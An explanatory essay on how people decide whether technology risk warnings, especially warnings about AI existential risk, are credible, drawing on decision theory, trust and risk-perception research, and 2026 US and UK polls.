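# How the Public Decides Whether a Technology Risk Warning Is Credible or Hype

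## Why people judge a warning by its source

Scientists warned the public about fallout from nuclear tests in the 1950s and about recombinant DNA (genes spliced from one organism into another) in the 1970s. Researchers and company executives now warn about artificial intelligence. Some of their warnings concern existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Psychologists, political scientists and historians have studied how people respond to such warnings. AI has made the subject newly interesting because, in polls from September 2026, most Americans took the danger seriously but distrusted the leaders of the companies that warn of it.

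The harm described in a warning is uncertain and usually lies in the future, and most listeners cannot test the claim. They are laypeople, meaning they have no specialist training in the technology at issue. Even a cardiologist is a layperson on reactor design. Specialists may not be much better placed. *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, an essay on the lessons of the cold fusion affair, points out that catastrophic risks from new technologies tend to be novel, rare and hard to study, so anyone who raises one has to speculate from scarce data and may meet disapproval as a doomsayer. Laypeople can still ask about the speaker's training, record, employer and allies.

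### Two ways to be wrong

A listener can ignore a true warning (a false negative) or act on a false one (a false positive), and the two errors rarely do equal harm. Suppose engineers warn that a new kind of factory may leak poison. Suppose also that a leak would do £1 billion of damage, and that a £10 million safety system would always prevent it.

| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
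|---|---|---|
| **Act on the warning** | £10 million (safety system, no leak) | £10 million (safety system, not needed) |
| **Ignore the warning** | £1,000 million (the leak) | £0 |

The safety system costs £10 million whether or not the danger is real. If *p* is the probability that it is real, ignoring the warning costs *p* × £1,000 million on average. The two costs are equal when *p* is 10/1,000, or 1 per cent, and above that the safety system is cheaper. For a listener who puts the probability at 5 per cent, the expected cost of ignoring the warning is £50 million, five times the cost of the safety system, even though the danger is probably not real.

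A precaution is worth taking when the probability of the danger exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. Spending £10 million to prevent a £1 billion loss is worthwhile if the chance of that loss is above one in 100, and for a £1 trillion loss the threshold falls to one in 100,000. If the precaution would prevent only half the damage, the threshold doubles. A public that responds sensibly to unlikely dangers will therefore usually find afterwards that it paid for precautions it did not need.

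The philosopher Huw Price (2024) summed up this reasoning in *Big bang, low bar*: the bigger the potential damage, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. He was criticizing a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and dismissed "fearmongering narratives". Price argued that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to rule out an AI catastrophe with the certainty needed when the stakes are so high, though he took no side on whether one will happen.

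Price took part of the argument from another philosopher, Heather Douglas, who observed that institutions already set the burden of proof according to how harmful each kind of error would be. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake. Price argues that a possible catastrophe should be treated like a possible heart attack, so those who want to dismiss it carry the heavier burden of proof.

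Price's historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the O-ring seals in the booster rockets, argued for hours that the weather was too cold to launch safely. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers, and seven people died. NASA's management had told investigators that it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed for the official inquiry estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might threaten the species, Price suggested using commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

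Price considered two objections. The first is that nobody has objective probabilities for an AI catastrophe. He replied that nobody had large statistical trials for *Challenger* either, and that risk managers routinely work from experts' rough judgments. The second, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can block anything by describing a large enough disaster. Price granted this in general, but answered that in practice people have to rely on the expertise of those raising the alarm, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny.

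That answer depends heavily on the speaker, because the calculation needs a value for *p* and a layperson has little to go on except the word of people who claim to know. The argument is also stronger against dismissing a warning than in favour of any given policy. Looking into a warning takes little effort, so the threshold for doing so is low. Halting a technology that would also have cured diseases means losing those cures, which raises the figures in the top row of the table and therefore the threshold.

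### Credibility

Credibility is the extent to which an audience believes a speaker is both competent and honest about a given subject. A speaker may have only one of these qualities. A company's chief engineer may know the product better than any outsider but have reasons to give a slanted account of it, while a campaigner may be sincere but wrong about the chemistry. Boisjoly's competence was unusually clear because he and his colleagues had designed the system whose failure they predicted. Price conceded that the link between expert and danger is looser for AI, and that the institutions that should weigh expert advice on it do not yet exist.

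He also recommended that decision-makers filter out attacks on the character and motives of those who warn, unless the attacks bear on the credibility of the advice. A safety board with its own engineers can do that. For a layperson, the exception covers nearly every attack, because the adviser's credibility is most of the evidence a layperson has.

An influential study seemed to show that people use trust as a substitute for knowledge. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, asked 91 people to rate the risks and benefits of 25 technologies and activities, how much they knew about each, and how much they trusted the authorities in charge. Trust correlated strongly with the risk and benefit ratings for hazards that people knew little about, but the researchers found no significant correlation for familiar hazards.

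A larger study did not support this division. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, asked 1,070 people the same questions about 33 hazards. People who trusted the authorities again saw less risk, but the link was modest, and it was slightly stronger where participants felt well informed. An exploratory analysis suggested that lacking personal control over a hazard makes people rely on trust a little more. So trust seems to influence risk judgments generally, including those of people who think they know the subject. Both studies measured trust in the people who manage a hazard, which tends to lower perceived risk. Trust in a person who raises the alarm should increase it, but neither study tested that.

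### The deficit model

Scientists and officials once commonly thought that people resist what experts tell them simply because they do not understand the science, and would be persuaded once somebody explained it. Researchers call this the deficit model. It arose in cases where the public seemed too frightened of a technology, such as nuclear power, but the same reasoning applies when the public seems not frightened enough.

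Nerlich (2017), in *Digging for the roots of the deficit model*, traced the term to a 1988 workshop paper in which Brian Wynne, a scholar of science and society, criticised the idea. She doubted that the Royal Society's 1985 Bodmer report, which critics often target, had ever expressed this view. The report did call for a better-informed public, but "not because the 'right' decisions would then be made". Nerlich acknowledged that later studies do seem to find the view among some scientists.

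If the model is right, people who know more science should be clearly more favourable to it. Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, pooled 193 national surveys from 40 countries and found only a weak link. After they allowed for age, sex and education, a person one standard deviation above average in scientific knowledge was 0.08 of a standard deviation more favourable. General scientific knowledge had almost no relation to views of genetically modified food and a slightly negative relation to views of environmental science.

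*Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) later extended the work to about 149,000 people in 144 countries. Better-informed people were more positive about science in every country except Morocco, though the link was again small. The test of knowledge was crude (one item asked whether the person had ever heard of a vaccine), but the two studies had broadly similar results. Knowledge was linked to attitudes toward science almost everywhere, but it left most of the variation in them unexplained.

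*Meta-analyses of the determinants and outcomes of belief in climate change*, which combined 25 polls and 171 academic studies from 56 nations, reported that values, ideologies and worldviews predicted belief better than education or how much people thought they knew. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who understood AI less were typically more open to it, because they were more likely to see it as magical. Differences in how much people feared AI's effect on humanity did not explain this greater openness.

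According to *Beyond deficit and coexistence*, Wynne argued that people often learn mistrust from dealing with institutions that ignore them. A committee of Britain's House of Lords moved in the same direction in 2000. It diagnosed a "crisis of trust" in science and asked researchers for more dialogue with the public, according to Research Professional News' *Twenty years after influential Lords report*. Physics World noted that the committee was writing just after the scandal over BSE, or mad cow disease, and during the row over genetically modified food.

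The summary of the US National Academies' *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017) calls the deficit model "wrong", while the body of the report says more mildly that it "frequently does not hold". Audiences may already understand what scientists know and still disagree, or act otherwise, because they also weigh their own goals and values. Researchers no longer treat ignorance as the whole explanation, but some scholars still defend a version of the model. *Political polarization of trust in science* argues for teaching the public how science works, while acknowledging that highly educated conservatives in one study distrusted climate science more than less educated conservatives did.

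### Believing, trusting, ranking and supporting

One flaw in the deficit model is that it treats "accepting" a warning as a single act. A person can believe the danger is real, trust the speaker, rank the issue as more important than others (its salience), or support some action, and none of these guarantees the others. Someone may distrust an executive who says on television that AI could kill millions, but believe the claim because a relative who writes software said the same. Another person may trust a scientist and believe the warning, but worry more about the rent. A third may rank the danger first but oppose a proposed licensing scheme because the government that would run it seems incompetent.

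Surveys that ask about only one of the four can mislead readers about the others. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) separates some of them. Before and after a Harvard talk on AI, audience members estimated the probability of existential risk, their confidence in that estimate and the risk's priority for the world. The median probability estimate, assuming that AI development continues unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Changes in probability and confidence were only weakly correlated (0.29), so the people who raised their estimates most were often not those whose confidence grew most.

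Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 50 per cent before the talk to 96 per cent afterwards, but people could agree without ranking it above anything else or giving anything up. The audience had also chosen to attend such a talk, so their initial 50 per cent agreement does not show what the general public thinks.

### Hype, distraction and capture

People who reject AI warnings tend to make one or more of three accusations:

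- The **hype charge** is the claim that a warning exaggerates a danger in order to advertise how powerful the technology is.
- The **distraction charge** is the claim that warnings of future catastrophe draw attention away from present harms.
- The **capture charge** is the claim that companies warn in order to obtain regulation that favours them over rivals.

Critics often mix these charges. The *Nature* editorial, as Price quotes it, made the distraction charge when it compared talk of existential risk to "a magician's sleight of hand" that hides the real issues. It added that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because "it encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". The claim about investment comes close to the hype charge. The claim about regulation is in tension with the capture charge, which holds that firms warn because they want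 regulation. Both claims could be true, since a firm might dread one kind of rule and welcome another, but a critic who makes both needs to say which rules they mean.

Any of the charges can be true while the others are false. A university scientist with nothing to sell may draw attention away from present harms. A large company may describe a danger accurately while lobbying for licences that only large companies can afford. A start-up may exaggerate a danger to impress investors while fighting every proposed rule. Only the hype charge includes a claim about the size of the danger, and a danger that has been exaggerated may still be large.

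A speaker who has an interest in giving a warning may still be sincere. A manufacturer of carbon monoxide alarms who warns householders about carbon monoxide is right and very likely means it, even though the warning sells more alarms. But the interest does affect how much the warning is worth as evidence. Suppose a listener thinks a danger has a 5 per cent chance of being real, and that a company would warn of it 90 per cent of the time if it were real and 30 per cent of the time if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the company's warning should raise the listener's estimate to about 14 per cent. If warning is so profitable that the company would do it 90 per cent of the time either way, the estimate should stay at 5 per cent. It should not drop to zero, and in the factory example 5 per cent was already five times the level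 at which the safety system paid for itself.

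## Who believes AI warnings and who dismisses them

From 13 to 15 September 2026, the London polling firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults how great a risk there was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. It ran the poll online for the news outlet Politico, days after a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic in protest and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent answered "almost certain", 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent called it moderate. The total is 63 per cent, the figure in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and other outlets rounded it to two thirds. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that 22 per cent saw a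 very small risk or none. The remaining 15 per cent or so were presumably unsure.

Public First also asked why AI leaders warn of human extinction. About half of the respondents thought the leaders sincerely believe their warnings, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important, which is almost the same as calling them hype. Landymore concluded that the sceptics "appear to be a loud minority", which fits the numbers. But only 22 per cent of respondents saw little or no risk from AI, so at least a few of those who chose "marketing" either saw a real danger or were unsure.

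In an earlier survey, Pew Research Center (2025) asked 5,023 adults a broader question about exaggeration. Twenty-two per cent said AI was "made a bigger deal than it really is", 38 per cent said a smaller deal, and 38 per cent said it was "described about right". The question covered AI in general, so someone who expects AI to cure cancer could say that people underrate it without fearing it.

### Concern without trust

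Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of American adults published on 30 September, found an even higher figure. Seventy-three per cent were very (38 per cent) or somewhat (35 per cent) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3 per cent trusted them a lot.

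The shares of Americans who were worried about the danger and who distrusted the executives add up to 147 per cent, so at least 47 per cent held both attitudes. If the two attitudes were unrelated, about 54 per cent would hold both.

People can distrust AI executives and still worry about AI, because the executives who warn about the technology also manage its risks. Doubting that they will manage those risks well makes AI look more dangerous, as the earlier studies of trust would suggest, while doubting what they say makes their warnings less convincing. Someone who thinks AI companies are reckless therefore has an extra reason to worry, whether or not she believes their public statements. Quinnipiac's question about trust did not separate these two kinds of distrust.

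People can also believe a speaker is sincere without trusting him. About half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders meant their warnings, but only 24 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents had some or a lot of trust in those leaders. If both polls describe the same public, at least roughly a quarter of Americans thought the leaders were sincere in warning of extinction but did not trust them.

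When AI companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A hypocrite believes in the danger and builds the technology anyway, so a listener who suspects hypocrisy can despise the companies and still accept the warning, while one who suspects marketing has a reason to discount it.

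Americans were already suspicious of AI companies' motives before September. From 13 to 15 May, CBS News (2026) and YouGov asked 2,064 adults whether the companies were encouraging AI's use for each of four purposes. Seventy-eight per cent said yes to "give themselves more power", and the same share said yes to replacing human workers. But 71 per cent also said yes to making scientific and medical advances, and 68 per cent to making tasks easier. At least 49 per cent must therefore have thought the companies wanted both power and scientific progress. The poll asked why companies promote AI, not why they warn about it, so it provides little evidence on the charge that they warn in order to get favourable regulation. None of these polls asked about that charge directly.

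Much of the distrust seems aimed at the industry more than at particular people. In a January 2026 poll of about 1,800 people by the campaign group Tech Oversight (2026), 44 per cent had no opinion of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, while 26 per cent viewed him favourably and 30 per cent unfavourably. Only 18 per cent had no opinion of Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Altman may have become better known since, but many people who distrust AI leaders probably know little about any one of them.

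Suspicion of AI companies does not reliably predict who finds their warnings persuasive. The consultancy Engagious (2026) tested a message telling people to worry about catastrophic AI risks because Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk had warned of them. Liberals found it fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Yet in the CBS News poll, liberals were the group most likely to think that AI companies wanted more power for themselves (86 per cent, against 75 per cent of conservatives). These were different samples, so the liberals whom the message convinced may not have been the suspicious ones. Still, if distrust of the companies' motives were enough to make people reject a warning, one would expect liberals to have found the message less convincing than conservatives did.

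### Party, age and experience

The political divide over AI is new. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 about AI causing the end of humanity. By September 2026, the share of liberals had risen to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives was almost unchanged at 44 per cent.

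Politico found a smaller gap. Seventy per cent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, as did 60 per cent of Donald Trump's voters. The questions differed, and so did the groups. Both candidates' voters include many moderates, which reduces the contrast between liberals and conservatives. Most Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk even though Trump has dismissed warnings of existential risk. Landymore reported that Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to choose "almost certain".

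Other polls suggest that the divide opened before the September warnings. In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) found that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. A year later, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters by a policy group, asked a similar question and found 52 per cent of Republicans and 61 per cent of Democrats more concerned. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) described a complete reversal in which party was more confident that AI would act in the public interest. In late 2024, 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans were confident. By August 2026, the figures were 44 per cent of Democrats and 56 per cent of Republicans. Overall confidence stayed at about 46 per cent, so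 the national average did not show the change. Group values may explain part of this shift.

The partisan divide is often small on questions about rules for AI but much larger on questions about the pace of development. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 88 per cent of Democrats and 83 per cent of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and the parties were within a point of each other on whether companies should have to show they can control smarter-than-human AI before building it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults taken from 24 to 28 September. About three quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Overall, 64 per cent thought so, 27 per cent thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought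 it was too slow.

Clearer Thinking, a research group, found no statistically significant link between politics and concern about AI. Its model explained only 8 per cent of the differences in concern between people, and only two traits, being a woman and being more spiritual, had even a modest effect. But the overall score combined 16 separate concerns, including inequality and the suffering of AI systems, so it could easily miss a political divide over extinction.

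Polls conflict on whether younger or older people are more concerned about AI. The AP-NORC pollsters found more concern among people under 30 than among those aged 60 or over. The AI Policy Institute found the reverse, with 41 per cent of voters aged 18 to 34 more concerned than excited, compared with 73 per cent of those 65 and older. The results may differ partly because the AI Policy Institute made people weigh concern against excitement. More of the younger voters were excited (26 per cent, against 12 per cent of the oldest), and a person can be excited about AI and still think it is coming too fast.

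People who know the technology first-hand are not clearly less worried about it. In an earlier American poll by YouGov, 63 per cent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them. Users and non-users differ in many other ways, so this does not show that using AI causes fear. In another YouGov survey, 41 per cent of Americans were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would cause the end of the human race, as were 43 per cent of those who had ever worked in the technology industry.

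### Belief and salience

Far more people believe AI is dangerous than treat it as a priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) covered a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not rank AI as an important issue.

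That leaves about 2 per cent of voters who both thought extinction likely and put AI among their top two issues, or roughly one in 13 of those who thought extinction likely. Rounding makes this a crude estimate, but it is hardly higher than the 6 per cent of all voters who put AI in their top two. Expecting AI to end the human race seems to have made people little more likely to prioritise it.

Lakshya Jain, *The Argument*'s director of political data, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs thought the danger would stay theoretical to voters until they saw AI affect their own lives. They noted that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. Jain compared the issue to abortion. Overturning *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular in advance, he said, but polls did not show how much it would hurt Republicans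 until it happened. Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make voters care about AI. Jain was tentative about the forecast and said that anyone who claimed to know the political implications was lying.

A feeling of helplessness may matter too. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which machines set out to kill everyone, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Voting may not seem to help much either. About four in ten Americans in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI, and voters who don't see one party as better on an issue have little reason to base their vote on it.

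"Don't care", in *The Argument*'s headline, is therefore too strong. People who rank AI third can still worry about it a good deal, and people who never think about AI when they vote may still want strict rules. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Engagious found that its respondents backed six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks.

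### Why the headline figures differ

A newspaper could use the following results to report that three quarters of the public fear AI or that only a quarter do.

| Poll | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
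| YouGov, earlier US poll | AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity | 44% |
| *The Argument*, May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |

The largest difference is between concern and likelihood. A person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 per cent can be very concerned about it without thinking it likely. Quinnipiac's wording was also broader, since it could include threats that people overcome and threats from AI systems that aren't acting alone. In a separate question, 52 per cent were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent were more worried about autonomous AI agents.

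In a December YouGov poll of 1,287 UK adults that used similarly broad wording, 75 per cent were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, and only 20 per cent were not very or not at all concerned.

Headline totals also depend on which answers pollsters include. Politico's 63 per cent includes the 26 per cent who chose "moderate", and Quinnipiac's 73 per cent includes the 35 per cent who were "somewhat" concerned. Without those milder answers, the totals fall to 37 and 38 per cent. "Moderate" has no fixed meaning, and respondents may well have chosen it for anything from a 1 per cent chance to a 50 per cent chance.

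"Likely" is not much more precise. In the same YouGov poll that put AI at 44 per cent, a quarter of Americans called an alien invasion at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, while 62 per cent said the same of an act of god and 70 per cent of nuclear weapons. Respondents could call every danger on the list likely because they rated each one separately. When YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) limited 1,128 adult citizens to three likely causes of extinction, only 55 per cent chose nuclear war.

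Even fewer people express concern about AI when the question doesn't suggest danger. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, voters apparently described their feelings about AI in their own words. Ten per cent said they were afraid or that it was dangerous, down from 16 per cent in 2023. Presumably, many more would have agreed that AI was dangerous if an interviewer had suggested it.

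That last possibility, called agreement bias or acquiescence, is that some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) shows how a one-sided statement can mislead. In it, 69.5 per cent of Americans expected harmful unintended outcomes from using AI in science and technology, but 51.7 per cent expected valuable ones. At least a fifth must have expected both, which is reasonable, but a report that quoted only the first figure would make the public sound gloomier than it is.

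The highest results in the AI Policy Institute survey, from 82 to 86 per cent, came from three agree-or-disagree statements. One of them joined two claims, that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure somebody addresses it, so a person who accepted only one had no accurate answer. Support for federal oversight ran from 59 to 78 per cent across eight other questions, five of which made people choose between two policies. Some of the difference must come from the policies themselves, because an off switch is easy to agree to. Two questions about local data centres allow a cleaner comparison, because both worded the ban the same way. Fifty-seven per cent preferred a ban when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but 38 per cent did when the alternative included safeguards.

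Adding a middle option similarly lowers support for a pause. When Politico offered two options, 48 per cent chose to pause AI development because it was already "good enough", and 31 per cent chose to continue for the sake of the benefits. When Quinnipiac offered four, 47 per cent wanted companies to slow down, and only 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, and that most were worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

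Firm dismissal varies less than belief in these surveys. Twenty-two per cent of Politico's respondents saw very little or no risk, 25 per cent of Quinnipiac's were not concerned, and the British figure was 20 per cent. The exception is YouGov's question about technology in general rather than AI, where 45 per cent were not concerned. That question asked whether a technology *will* end the human race, which sets a high bar for concern.

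Timing may have raised the September figures, since YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the same week as a series of warnings about the technology. But more general attitudes hardly changed in the United States. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives in March, and 53 per cent in September. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who said so at 63 per cent in February, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64 per cent after the warnings. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Pew let people answer "not sure" and 16 per cent did.

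Fear of extinction could have jumped in September without changing either of those answers. A pollster could have detected a jump only by asking the same question about extinction shortly before and after the warnings, but YouGov's two sets of results for liberals and conservatives are three years apart.

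## How the kind of danger affects whether a warning is taken seriously

An engineer may find it easier to alarm the public about a nuclear power station than about household wiring, even if the wiring kills more people. Psychologists began measuring such differences in the 1970s. In what is called psychometric research, they ask people to rate many hazards on the same scales and look for patterns in the ratings.

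### Dread and the unknown

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues set the model for this research in *How safe is safe enough?* (1978). They asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine scales, which *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* lists. Four scales concerned knowledge and timing: how new the risk was, how soon it did harm, and how well science and the people exposed to it understood it. The other five measured whether people took the risk voluntarily, whether they could control it, whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers, whether they dreaded it or could think about it calmly, and how severe its consequences were.

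To turn such ratings into a map, researchers first average them into a table with a row for each hazard and a column for each scale. They then work out which columns rise and fall together. If people rate mostly the same hazards as uncontrollable and catastrophic, those two columns contain much the same information. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, replaces each group of related columns with one combined score, or factor. A hazard's scores on the two main factors give its position on the map.

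A hazard rates high on the factor called dread if it seems catastrophic, deadly and hard to control, and high on the factor called unknown if it seems new, unfamiliar and poorly understood, or does its harm after a delay. In *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic reported that dread was more closely linked than the unknown factor to how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

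In the early ratings, people placed nuclear power near the bad end of almost every scale. They saw its risks as involuntary, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic and deadly. They gave much milder ratings to electricity from other sources, a hazard they lived with every day. They also gave milder ratings to X-rays, so radiation alone can't explain the fear of nuclear power.

Later work suggests that two factors are too few. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk on nine similar scales. Two components accounted for almost 80 per cent of the variation in the ratings, but most of that came from the first, which resembled dread. The second explained barely more than the third. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) examined Americans' views of Covid-19, mpox and the vaccines against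 them. In two of the four cases, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third factor.

*Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* is more critical of the psychometric model. It argues that novelty has little influence on perceived risk and that the model leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained. Yet the nine scales predicted about 82 per cent of the variation in Hussain and colleagues' risk ratings. The disagreement is probably partly because Hussain and colleagues were predicting averages, which hide the differences between people. A model can accurately predict that the public fears nuclear power more than bicycles but be little use for predicting which of two neighbours is more afraid of nuclear power.

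### AI on the map

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), drawing on earlier studies, describes AI as typically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability. On those ratings, it would resemble nuclear power. The novelty may wear off as people use chatbots every day, but the feeling of having no control may persist. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, complained about a lack of control rather than unfamiliarity.

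People can give a disaster a high dread score and still consider it fairly unlikely. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* gives nuclear war as an example. PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* reports that, in a representative survey of Germans, how likely people thought an AI scenario was had little or no correlation with how risky they thought it was. A vivid description of an AI catastrophe may therefore make it seem worse without making it seem more probable.

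### Judging by feeling

People often judge both the risk and the benefit of a thing from an overall good or bad feeling about it, a shortcut psychologists call the affect heuristic. This would explain why people who rate a technology as risky also tend to rate it as not very useful. In reality, riskier technologies are probably more useful on average, because societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless.

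Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tested the idea with two experiments in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. In the first, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants. Some took as long as they liked, while others had about five seconds per item, which left little time to weigh pros and cons. The students under time pressure tended more strongly to rate riskier items as less beneficial. The average correlation between an item's risk and benefit ratings was −0.37 with time pressure and −0.12 without it (−1 would be a perfect inverse relation).

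In the second experiment, 213 American students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short passage about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated them again. One group read that nuclear power reduced dependence on imported oil and could meet growing demand for electricity. On average, they then rated it as less risky, although the passage didn't mention safety. Passages about the benefits of gas and preservatives also lowered their risk ratings. Similarly, information about risks changed ratings of benefits. After students read about nuclear power's good safety record, their average rating of its risks fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

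Many of the students did not react this way. Only half of the ratings that the passages targeted moved in the intended direction. When one did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45 per cent of cases, stayed the same in 31 per cent and moved the opposite way in 23 per cent. Passages that played down the benefits of nuclear power and preservatives did not make either seem riskier. Still, *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* replicated the main result in two further studies with a stricter analysis.

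When an AI executive promises cures for disease and warns of extinction in the same interview, listeners who use this heuristic and rely on one overall feeling should find the warning less frightening and the promises less attractive. But many people judge the benefits and risks separately, including the Americans in the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey who expected both valuable and harmful results from AI in science.

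When nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of a few atoms, came to public attention, most people had not thought about it and so had little feeling about it to rely on. *Anticipating the perceived risk of nanotechnologies* (Satterfield, Kandlikar and colleagues, 2009) pooled 22 surveys from North America, Europe and Japan. People who expected more benefit than risk outnumbered those who expected the reverse by about three to one, but 44 per cent were unsure. Unfamiliarity did not make people much more averse to the technology, which counts against the idea that people automatically fear the unknown. The researchers thought opinion could easily change, and a separate experiment found that people with different values disagreed more after reading about the subject.

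Fewer people have no view on AI, judging by Politico's poll, in which roughly 15 per cent seem to have been unsure. Anyone who warns about AI now has to contend with feelings most listeners already have.

### Weighing AI's risks against its benefits

*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) estimated how heavily people weigh risk when judging AI. The researchers asked 52 people from Germany and 60 from China about 71 things AI might do within ten years, from diagnosing illness to destroying humanity. Each participant rated 15 of these, chosen at random, for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value (how positive or negative the prospect seemed). The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100. They recruited participants through personal contacts, so both samples were young and highly educated, and neither represents its country.

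The researchers then used regression, which estimates how much the value rating changes when risk changes and benefit stays the same, or the reverse. The results give a formula for each country:

- Germany: value = −10.3 − (0.337 × risk) + (0.715 × benefit)
- China: value = +10.3 − (0.463 × risk) + (0.484 × benefit)

The formulas seem to use the ordinary −100 to +100 scale, since on that scale they reproduce each country's average value rating to within a point. One chart in the study does label the weights "standardized", but that would normally make the first number in each formula zero.

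Suppose people rate a new use of AI at +20 for risk and +40 for benefit. The German formula gives a value of −10.3 − 6.7 + 28.6, or +11.6. Now suppose a warning raises the risk rating to +60. If the affect heuristic applies, the warning may also lower the benefit rating, perhaps to +20.

| | Risk | Benefit | Value, Germany | Value, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | +20 | +40 | +11.6 | +20.4 |
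| The warning raises perceived risk | +60 | +40 | −1.9 | +1.9 |
| It also lowers perceived benefit | +60 | +20 | −16.2 | −7.8 |

The 40-point rise in risk lowers support for the technology more in China (18.5 points) than in Germany (13.5 points). In Germany, the 20-point fall in benefit lowers support slightly more than the rise in risk does. A warning might therefore turn Germans against a technology largely by making it seem less useful. This is only an illustration, because Brauner and colleagues derived the weights by comparing different statements at one moment, not by warning people and measuring what changed.

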